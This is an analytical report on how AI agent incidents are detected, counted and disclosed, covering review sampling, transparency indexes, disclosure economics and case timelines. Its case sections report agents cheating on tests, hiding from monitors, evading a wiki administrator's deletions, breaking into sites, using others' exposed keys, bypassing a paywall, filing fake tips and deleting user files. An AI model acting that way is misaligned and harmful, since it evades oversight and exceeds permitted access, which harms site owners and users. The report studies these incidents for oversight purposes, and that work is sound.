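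Pistillo and colleagues worry about many flags arriving at once. They point out that at 50 reviews a week, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take years to clear. That holds if all 5,000 flags survive Anthropic's filters and the company doesn't assign more reviewers, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that it might. The estimate is too pessimistic if it refers to flags that haven't been filtered, since the filters already reduce 100,000 of those to 50 each week.

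They propose testing people and software together by planting known flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many nobody catches. US airports similarly project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more attentive than usual, so the result would probably overstate everyday detection. Apollo Research, where the authors work, has run such tests on some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors. No company has published a comparable test of the people who review the flags, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

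### What a random sample could establish

Suppose a company has records of 100 million agent runs, and reviewers read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no incident. If the true share of runs with an incident is p, the chance of drawing 10,000 runs without one is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, which is the 95% upper bound on the incident rate. At that upper bound, about 30,000 of the 100 million runs would contain an incident.

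The bound assumes that the reviewers recognise every incident they read. If they recognise only half, a run has a p/2 chance of containing an incident they would notice, so the bound on p doubles to 6 in 10,000. The clean sample would then be consistent with up to 60,000 incidents at the company.

Halving the bound requires reading twice as many runs. Even if reviewers caught every incident in the runs they read, they would have to read three million runs and find none to show that there were at most 100 incidents among the 100 million. At five minutes per run, that would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working for a year. A monitor could read three million runs much faster, but the company would then need a reliable estimate of the monitor's recall.

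Reading 50 random transcripts a week would be nearly useless for finding rare incidents. If reviewers found none in a week, they could conclude only that fewer than about 6% of all transcripts contained one. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic's reviewers to focus on the most suspicious cases.

Flagged runs are not a random sample, so nobody can calculate an overall incident rate from them. Which runs get flagged depends on the monitor's instructions and on what the filters discard. If ten of 50 reviewed transcripts contained real incidents, the 20% rate would apply only to transcripts that reached reviewers, not to all 100 million runs. It would also be wrong to assume that the unflagged runs contained no incidents. A company could estimate what it misses by having people also read a random sample of unflagged runs, subject to the same arithmetic.

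Random samples can also miss a large event if it is concentrated in a few runs. If the runs of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were scattered among 100 million runs, a random sample of 10,000 would have a 93% chance of containing none of them. Sampling at least a few runs from every evaluation would be much more likely to find such an event, but the company would have to keep a complete list of its evaluations.

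### Aggregate studies of customer use

Developers also analyse customers' records in bulk, using a model to read them. The most detailed example is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on data from late 2025 and early 2026: 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from Anthropic's public API, and interactive Claude Code sessions, including a sample of 500,000.

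For the API, Claude scored each tool call in context from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores. They analysed single tool calls because Anthropic cannot reliably link a customer's separate API requests into one session. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so they could follow its sessions from beginning to end.

Software engineering made up nearly half of the API tool calls. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% is best read as an upper limit, because Anthropic's staff found that Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when there was none. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible.

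People had some part in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still supervising, in a different way.

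The median turn, the stretch in which Claude Code works before stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A later Anthropic study used the same general approach to examine how people with different levels of expertise direct Claude Code. It covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026.

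The February study is good evidence of what customers use agents for, but it can't supply an incident rate, because the researchers classified actions by type and did not determine whether the agent had permission for each one. An email the user asked for and one the agent sent against instructions could fall into the same cluster. Sampling single tool calls also makes it hard to recognise harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps.

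Anthropic often couldn't tell whether the actions were real. One of the riskiest clusters consisted of planting hidden code to steal access keys. The researchers believe many such cases were security tests, but they couldn't check this using the customers' data. They also couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place. Someone at the customer's company might also have reviewed an action after Anthropic could no longer see it.

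To keep customers from being identified, Anthropic excludes any cluster with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers, so a task that only a handful of customers perform doesn't appear in the results. A new type of misuse tried by two or three people would therefore be excluded before any researcher saw it.

### The case against reading more

People put personal information into prompts and expect the company that runs the model to keep it private. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) treats this as one of the main obstacles to monitoring AI after release. The privacy concern is stronger for agents, because an agent with access to an email account can bring into the transcript messages from people who never agreed to the developer's terms.

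Stein and colleagues reply that users can donate their records for research, or companies can anonymise the data and use analysis methods that protect privacy. Donation respects consent, but the sample is self-selected, and someone who uses an agent to commit fraud is unlikely to volunteer the transcript. Bulk analysis includes people who would never volunteer, but it loses small clusters. Both methods can improve knowledge of ordinary use, but neither is a good way to find a rare incident.

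Governments could also request statistics that don't require a person to read anyone's conversations. Stein and colleagues suggest data such as the volume of model use by industry and how much tool access applications give models. Such totals would help with a different problem, which is that there is no count of agent activity to compare known incidents with. Companies may object that the totals reveal where their business is growing.

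Privacy explains much less about internal use, where agents work on the developer's own systems for its own employees, and many evaluations and training runs involve no human user. Charnock and colleagues say coverage of internal agents is uneven because running the most capable monitors on all traffic is very expensive, so developers use cheaper ones broadly and reserve the best for the activity they consider riskiest.

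## What do developers choose to publish?

The law requires developers to report only some of the incidents they find in their transcripts. Developers decide whether to disclose the rest. Two research projects have measured how much developers disclose. The AI Agent Index covers agent products, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the companies that build the underlying models. Both concern products on the market, so they are weak evidence of what developers disclose about internal use, evaluations and training.

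### Thirty agents and 45 fields

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates that AI search tools had suggested. An agent qualified if it could pursue a broad goal with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, and change things on a computer as well as read them. It had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows.

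The researchers recorded 45 facts about each of the 30 agents, from its price to its emergency stop, for a total of 1,350 fields. Seven of them each coded certain fields for all 30 agents to keep the standard consistent, and a colleague checked each entry. The researchers then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Only 23% responded in any form, and 4 of 30 gave substantive comments.

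Eight of the 45 fields concern safety:

- guardrails against harmful actions;
- sandboxing, which isolates the agent from other systems;
- risk evaluation;
- safety evaluations;
- third-party testing;
- benchmark results;
- bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws;
- known incidents.

The 30 agents have 240 safety fields in total, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Across all 1,350 fields, they found none for 227 (17%). If they counted missing information the same way in both cases, only about 8% of the fields outside safety had none.

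The gap is widest for test results. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers of 15 agents referred to a general safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks describe how a company intends to manage risk, but not how a particular agent performed.

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a system's capabilities, risks and test results. Staufer and colleagues list only four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Their case study of ChatGPT Agent gives the number as two.) For other agents, the best available document is often the underlying model's card. That card doesn't cover how the agent behaves with its particular tools, memory and permissions, which a different company may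 have added. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still follow an instruction hidden in a web page that the agent opens.

Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

Disclosure varied greatly between products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one. Of the safety fields, 66% were blank for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. The figures for business and browser agents are too close to support a ranking, and an earlier count in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) had them in the opposite order, with 63% blank for business agents and 64% for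 browser agents.

### What a blank field proves

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they searched public documents and found no information, and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. The 135 blanks are all "None found", so they don't show that a company ran no tests or that its agent had no incidents. The company may have tested the agent and kept the results private, shared them only with customers, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two that the researchers covered.

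Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework, but the researchers caution that the others may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

Researchers can also miss information that is public. In February 2026 the University of Cambridge reported that five of the 30 agents had publicly known security incidents or concerns. The version of the paper for a June conference lists eight. Both versions describe the public record at the end of 2025, so the three additions presumably came from further searching or recoding, not from new incidents. But the later version also has more blank fields overall, 227 compared with 198.

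*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors directly. For six companies, a human team and an AI agent both searched for the same 100 pieces of information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the people had missed on 13 of the 100, and missed material that the people had found on 8. The team also had to discard some of the agent's results that only looked relevant. When all 13 companies in that index reviewed their draft scores, their corrections and additions raised the average by almost 10 points. The AI Agent Index received far fewer corrections, so some of the information it left blank is probably public.

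A blank entry for known incidents in the AI Agent Index is especially hard to interpret. Security researchers or the people affected had already made the listed incidents public, so an agent with none listed may be safe, or outsiders may never have examined it closely.

The blanks are still harmful, because an unpublished safety test is no more useful to a customer comparing two agents than a test the company never ran.

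### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model and how they run the business around it. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the three years of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The average in 2024 was 58, and Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presents the drop as a decline in transparency. Part of the drop comes from changes in the measurement. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored 32 or less. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

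Some companies did become less open by any standard. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 late.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% (7 of 23) in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a project page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Another considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do. A third said its team was too busy.

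The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, that they considered too important to leave out. They did not score the other ten, among them Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. The average of 40.69 therefore covers only the companies that cooperated and these six. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the average could well have been lower if all 23 had been scored.

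Little of the score concerns agent incidents. The most relevant indicators are a group of seven on what a company does after releasing a model, and companies met 43% of these on average. Only two of the seven measure whether a company discloses security incidents or misuse. The other five cover matters such as bug bounties and channels for user feedback, so a company could meet them without publishing a single incident.

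Outsiders also lack the usage figures needed to calculate how often the kinds of incidents that get published occur. According to Wan and colleagues, no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model.

Neither project appears to have published a newer edition. The AI Agent Index (2025) home page still showed the 2025 edition in June 2026.

### Whose incidents are on METR's list?

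METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects detailed accounts of what agents did, which neither index does. It covers cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR compiled the list for its early 2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and has kept adding to it. In June 2026 it held 44 incidents.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number | Who decided what to reveal |
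|---|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations of the companies' models | 18 | METR |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Anthropic |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 | OpenAI |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 | Companies in the assessment |

METR found the 24 public cases by having an AI agent search published documents. METR included every incident described in enough detail, except tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It believes that most of the incidents happened in real use, which could include work for a developer's own staff as well as for customers.

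A reader might conclude from the table that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, and that Google's and Meta's never do. But a company's count depends on three things: how many incidents occurred, what share of them the company noticed and what share of those it described in public. Suppose company A has 100 incidents, notices 40% and publishes half of those. It contributes 20 to the list. Company B has 400 incidents, notices 10% and publishes 5% of those, so it contributes two. The list would show ten times as many incidents for A, although B had four times as many. (These numbers are invented.)

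Comparisons between one developer's models have the same weakness. Of the 21 incidents from Anthropic, 13 involved Claude Mythos Preview, seven involved Claude Opus 4.7 and one involved Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have the most incidents because it behaved worse, because it did more unsupervised work, or because Anthropic watched it more closely or wrote a more detailed card.

The other measure of openness puts the two main contributors in the opposite order. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI met five of the seven indicators for what companies do after release, while Anthropic met four. Anthropic also declined to prepare a transparency report that year. A company can publish many incidents without taking part in a survey, or publish few despite having good reporting policies.

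Publication can be selective even without a commercial motive. METR identified more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating, and listed only the 18 incidents it found most interesting after a quick review. That is a sensible way to assemble instructive examples, but it left out more than four in five known cases.

The two anonymous incidents are few, given that four large companies had agreed to share non-public information, but this doesn't prove that the companies held back. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That statement can't cover any information the companies didn't share with METR.

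Selection also affects which kinds of incidents appear on the list. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. In none did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if a company had applied it. This is reassuring about the 44 incidents but much weaker evidence about agents in general, because an agent that had erased such evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list.

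METR writes that it "cannot rule out the existence of much more severe incidents" that companies either failed to catch or did not report to METR or the public. From outside, a company that knows about an incident and keeps quiet looks the same as one that doesn't know. Economists have worked out what outsiders should infer from silence in both cases.

### When silence gives a company away

If a seller can prove the quality of its product at no cost, buyers will treat silence as bad news, and nearly every seller will disclose. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, reached this result independently in 1981.

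Suppose that companies' safety records are spread evenly between 0, the worst possible, and 1, a perfect record. Every company knows its own record and can publish it but can't falsify it. If all of them stay silent, customers assume each has the average record, 0.5. Any company with a record above 0.5 then gains by publishing. Customers realise that the companies still silent lie between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so every company above 0.25 now gains by publishing. The same reasoning repeats at 0.125 and below, until only a company with the worst possible record has nothing to gain.

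Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that a company always knows its own record. In his model, a company knows it only with probability p, and a company that doesn't know can't prove its ignorance. Customers can therefore no longer assume that every silent company is hiding a bad record.

Let t be the record that customers attribute to a silent company. A company that knows its record will publish it if it is above t and stay silent if it is below. The silent companies then consist of two groups:

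- companies that don't know their record, which make up a share 1 − p of all companies and have an average record of 1/2;
- companies that know their record is below t, which make up a share pt of all companies and have an average record of t/2.

Customers judge silence correctly when t equals the average over both groups:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

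t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If a company has a 50% chance of knowing its own record (p = 0.5), the threshold for publishing is 0.41. A company that knows its record is 0.3 stays silent, and customers treat its record as 0.41 because it might be one of the many companies that don't know theirs. At p = 0.9 the threshold falls to 0.24, and the same company would publish.

By the same formula, the share of all companies that stay silent is √(1 − p). Among silent companies, the share hiding a known record is 1 − √(1 − p).

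| Chance that a company knows its record (p) | Informed companies stay silent below | Share of all companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

For agent incidents, p is the chance that a company kept its logs, examined them and recognised what they contained. Outsiders should infer little from a company's silence if they know it deletes transcripts after a month and reads almost none of them. They should worry much more about a company's silence if they have credible evidence that it keeps its logs and reviews them well. The coverage and detection figures that GovAI asks developers to publish would therefore also help outsiders interpret months in which a developer reports nothing.

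In Dye's model, though, a silent company has no reason to supply that evidence. If customers raised their estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.9, they would lower their estimate of a silent company's record from 0.41 to 0.24. This may help explain why developers publish so little about how well their monitoring works, but not why OpenAI and Anthropic have published some coverage figures.

### How well the theory fits AI developers

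The 135 blank fields are hard to reconcile with the 1981 result, which predicts that nearly every company would fill them in. Dye's uncertainty about what a developer has found can explain silence about incidents, but not about facts a developer must know, such as how much data it used to train its main model. Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 13 developers disclosed this amount.

One explanation for silence is that publishing has a cost. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose every company knows its record, publishing costs c on the same scale, and only companies with records above a threshold t publish. Customers assume that silent companies average t/2, so a company exactly at the threshold receives t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't. Setting these equal gives t = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, companies with records below 0.2 stay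 silent even though everybody knows that they know their records. For training data, Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as one such cost.

Legal liability probably also affects whether developers disclose incidents. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which can help a developer defend itself in court. Twelve published capability tests, which help to sell the product. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model, and Wan and colleagues note that such results could invite lawsuits from customers harmed by those risks. Liability could explain this pattern, although risk evaluations also cost more to produce than terms of use.

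Liability could also reduce what companies know. In Dye's model, examining its logs never hurts a company, because the company can keep a bad result to itself. In a real lawsuit, a claimant may obtain internal documents, and a record that staff knew about a problem can hurt the company more than not knowing would. A company that fears this has a reason to examine its logs less, which lowers p and makes its silence safer.

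Incidents also fit the theory badly because the 1981 argument relies on the companies with the best records to disclose first. Those companies gain the most from proving how good their records are. But a company whose agents caused no incidents can only say that it found none, and outsiders can't check that claim without access to its logs and review process. If the best companies can't distinguish themselves, the slightly worse ones face less pressure to publish, so the chain of disclosures may never begin.

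Reputation seems to give companies a reason to avoid a low transparency ranking, but little reason to seek a high one. Wan and colleagues suggest this is why Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the Transparency Index. These are the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. The fall in participation is consistent with this explanation, since companies would hardly have dropped out if customers had punished them for it.

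A planned share offering would bring a developer closer to the situation that Dye analysed, in which managers care what investors will pay. Bad news costs a company most just before it sells shares. But US law lets investors sue a company that leaves material facts out of its offering documents. This would probably push the developer to disclose an incident large enough to threaten its revenue. It would do little to make the developer disclose minor cases of agents exceeding their instructions, because few investors would change their minds over one of them.

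Developers do publish findings that make them look bad. Most of METR's public cases come from Anthropic's own documents, and Anthropic has also admitted that its reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings from its monitors. Dye's model allows for this. In the model, a company publishes whenever its record is better than what customers would assume if it published nothing. That assumption is always below average, so some below-average records are published. They make up about 15% of published records at p = 0.5 and 34% at p = 0.9.

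A developer may also publish incidents because its staff believe the public ought to know, or because it has promised to report and would look bad if it stopped. Publishing minor incidents can also be good advertising for a company that sells itself as careful, because the list is evidence that someone reads the logs. For the same reason, any later silence from that company is more suspicious.

The best way to tell general candour from selective disclosure would be to check whether a company publishes its worst incidents as readily as its mild ones. Outsiders can rarely do this, because they would need to know about the incidents the company left out. In all three models, a company either publishes its true record or says nothing, but a real developer can also describe an incident in two sentences and omit what would show how serious it was. METR found that the public material on an incident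 often contains very limited information, which made the incidents harder to grade.

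## How have agent incidents come to light?

Victims, volunteers or journalists sometimes reveal an incident that the developer has not disclosed. How an incident comes to light affects how soon the public learns of it and how much they learn. Nearly all the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 happened in developers' evaluations or training. The main exceptions are cases in which agents deleted customers' files.

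### Found by the victim

The Hugging Face break-in happened during hacking evaluations, and OpenAI attributes it mainly to a research model that it used only internally. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July 2026 and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were the attackers. It announced that they were on 21 July.

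The public learned of this attack eight days after it began, mainly because Hugging Face had the logs and staff to recognise a break-in that a smaller victim might have missed.

It is hard to give a single date when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. Some of its staff had seen the agents' message board by late May. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), the company stopped the agents from posting after an internal security incident on 4 July, but the agents then set up a new board. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

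The first accounts were also incomplete. OpenAI later said that the agents had affected more outside organisations than it first reported, and that those affected included customers of other companies that host AI systems. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, relayed the update at the end of July in its bulletin *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

### The German wiki

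DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, it had received about ten edits in 20 years before automated accounts began filling it with pages on 11 May 2026. The accounts belonged to OpenAI agents working on test questions. They left one another answers, along with advice on cheating and hiding from human monitors.

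The site's administrator was the first outsider to notice the pages, but took them for spam. For five days the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. When agents worked out that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they gave some pages names beginning with "ZZZ" so that those would be deleted last. The administrator could see all the evidence but had no reason to connect it with an AI company's tests.

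Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* reports that two independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while searching the web for agents operating outside their authorised environments. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and public server logs linked much of the traffic to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. Reuters reported the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

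Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say in its statement when it had learned of the activity. Researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective report that the agents' edits stopped abruptly after visits linked to known OpenAI addresses. They take this as a sign that staff had found the wiki and shut the agents down.

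If that is right, someone at OpenAI probably knew by early summer, although a visit doesn't prove that the visitor understood what the pages were. Gulf News ends its chronology of the edits on 22 June, 74 days before the Reuters story. Nolan, however, describes the activity as lasting roughly two months, which would put its end in July. The evidence makes it hard to accept the claim in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that outside researchers, not OpenAI, found the activity, though the researchers were certainly the first to make it public.

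OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. By this account, OpenAI had detected the episode but decided it did not warrant publication. In a statement of 5 September, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

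The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when the report arrived. Therefore, nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether the Commission heard about the incident before the press did.

Other researchers then looked for similar sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes several of their finds:

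- a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited almost 30 times from May to July;
- simple text-sharing sites, where agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa;
- an FBI site for public crime statistics, from which agents drew data with access keys that other people had left exposed online;
- a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, where agents' requests had left their crime-data queries and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

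By 10 September, a group of volunteers believed they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that much of this has not been independently confirmed, and that most of the new sites could not be tied to any company. The volunteers could read what the agents had posted but could not tell who was running them.

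Volunteers can find agents this way only where the agents leave traces that outsiders can read. Wikis keep a public history of every edit, and many of these agents had put their developer's name in their usernames. Volunteers could not have found an agent that altered a private database under an ordinary-looking account.

### Confirmed after press reports

A Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test in May, and Google confirmed this only after the press reported it. OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents only after others published them. The Business Times gives the example of an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository where programmers download software packages.

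A developer may also have already published an incident, but in terms too general for anyone to recognise it. In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude had sometimes got round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and that some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Axios later connected this with Georgia. On 25 October Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach the state's aggregate voter counts, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026). Anthropic said that Claude had not entered the voter registration system or changed any records.

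A Georgia election official who read the earlier post could not have known that it might concern Georgia. Even after a developer publishes a summary of an incident, the people it affected may still not know about it.

### Found when a developer looked back

Anthropic found most of its cases by rereading transcripts. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations, some of which dated back to April, according to the Anadolu news agency. It had begun the review that month, and an October post describes how the search widened. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the post at length.

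Reviewers started with hacking evaluations in which the internet was supposed to be switched off. They then checked many more runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that gave it access on purpose. In these runs, they first looked for incidents as serious as the July ones and found none. They then searched for milder cases, in which a model had used real websites in ways Anthropic did not intend. The July disclosure did not include these milder cases because nobody had looked for them yet.

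In one incident, during a test on 18 July, Claude came across a Philadelphia website that asked the public for information about an unsolved murder. It invented a sighting near the scene and submitted it as a tip. The site's spam filter stopped the message before homicide detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company said Claude appeared to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

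In another incident, Claude submitted 20 visa applications to a live US State Department website during internal tests. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not breached. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that Anthropic had detected these incidents in late September. Anthropic informed officials on 8 October and published its post the following evening.

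News reports disagree about when the agent filed the visa applications. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. If PJ Media's dates are right, most of the applications went unreported to the government for over 13 months. If HuffPost Greece's are right, the delay for most was between 38 and 68 days, but the agent filed them after Anthropic had started its review and disclosed the July incidents, so similar behaviour continued while the company was looking for it. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

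On 16 September, OpenAI published six of its own cases of misalignment (behaviour that the developer did not intend) in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so OpenAI had known about the cases for 38 to 114 days before publishing them.

Of these incidents, the one with the longest delay began when OpenAI asked an unreleased model for the names and identification numbers of lakes above a certain size. The model found the correct answer with a short program, but it also had to cite a source, so it uploaded its own file to a public file-hosting site and cited that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the test to October 2025. OpenAI discovered the upload about seven months later and disclosed it almost four months after that.

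### Told late to a government

TVN24 lists break-ins by OpenAI's models at government websites in Australia and the United States. The Australian break-in took place in June 2026 and involved a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the break-in and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI knew.

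By comparison, Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police after finding the murder tip. A company needs some time to confirm that a transcript shows a real action on a real site, especially if it is reviewing many transcripts. But the site's owner can't start investigating until the company tells it, and its logs may be expiring in the meantime. After the visa case, the US government's new Super Intelligence Force said companies must disclose incidents immediately, though it named no penalty for failing to.

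### Seen at once by users

In July 2026 several software developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a 12 July entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes affected users in many countries and the loss of whole operational databases. Software wrote part of the entry from press coverage, so it is better evidence that people made these reports than of exactly what happened on each machine.

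These incidents happened while customers were using the agents, and nobody had to search for them. A programmer whose database has vanished knows that something is wrong, usually knows which agent was running, and can post about it the same day without waiting for the agent's developer or a regulator to act. But the programmer may not know why the agent deleted it, and other people may have lost files without saying so publicly.

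### How long each stage took

The table covers the cases from developers' own work for which most dates are public. The last column shows the time from the first known act to the first publication by anyone. A dash means the accounts cited above give no date.

| Case | Act | Operator knew | Authority heard | Public | Days from act to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | From 8 July 2026 | Between 17 and 21 July | – | 16 July | 8 |
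| German wiki | From 11 May 2026 | Weeks before publication, perhaps in June | By 7 September | 4 September | 116 |
| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 83 |
| Visa application in May | May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 131–161 |
| Uploaded lake data | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | – | 16 September 2026 | 320–350 |

The delays arose at different stages. With the Philadelphia murder tip, 72 of the 83 days passed before anyone at Anthropic found the transcript, so faster detection would have helped. Most of the delay with the wiki may have come after OpenAI knew about it, so faster detection may have made little difference to what the public knew.

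The delay in the Hugging Face row also depends on whose disclosure is counted. The victim published after eight days, and the company whose agents were responsible published after 13.

### Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents

Manifold Security's Agent Incident Ledger (October 2026) sorts a larger set of cases by how they came to light. Manifold sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if customers believe that agent incidents are common and that companies notice them late. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October, and the agents' actions took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The ledger includes only publicly reported incidents in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend.

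| How the incident came to light | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Later review | 18 | 31% |
| Someone saw the damage | 16 | 27% |
| A security control caught it | 11 | 19% |
| Outside report | 8 | 14% |
| Not stated | 6 | 10% |

Nobody knows whether security controls catch more or less than 19% of agent incidents. If a control blocks an agent before it does any harm, the company has little reason to publish the event, and the ledger's rule might exclude it anyway. This makes controls look less effective than they are, but the ledger also lacks incidents that nobody noticed, which makes controls look more effective.

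The ledger's categories also overlap. The wiki case could arguably go in at least three of them, because an administrator saw the damage, OpenAI's staff apparently found out, researchers discovered the pages independently and a news agency published the story. The case might not belong in the ledger at all, since The Next Web notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the wiki activity.

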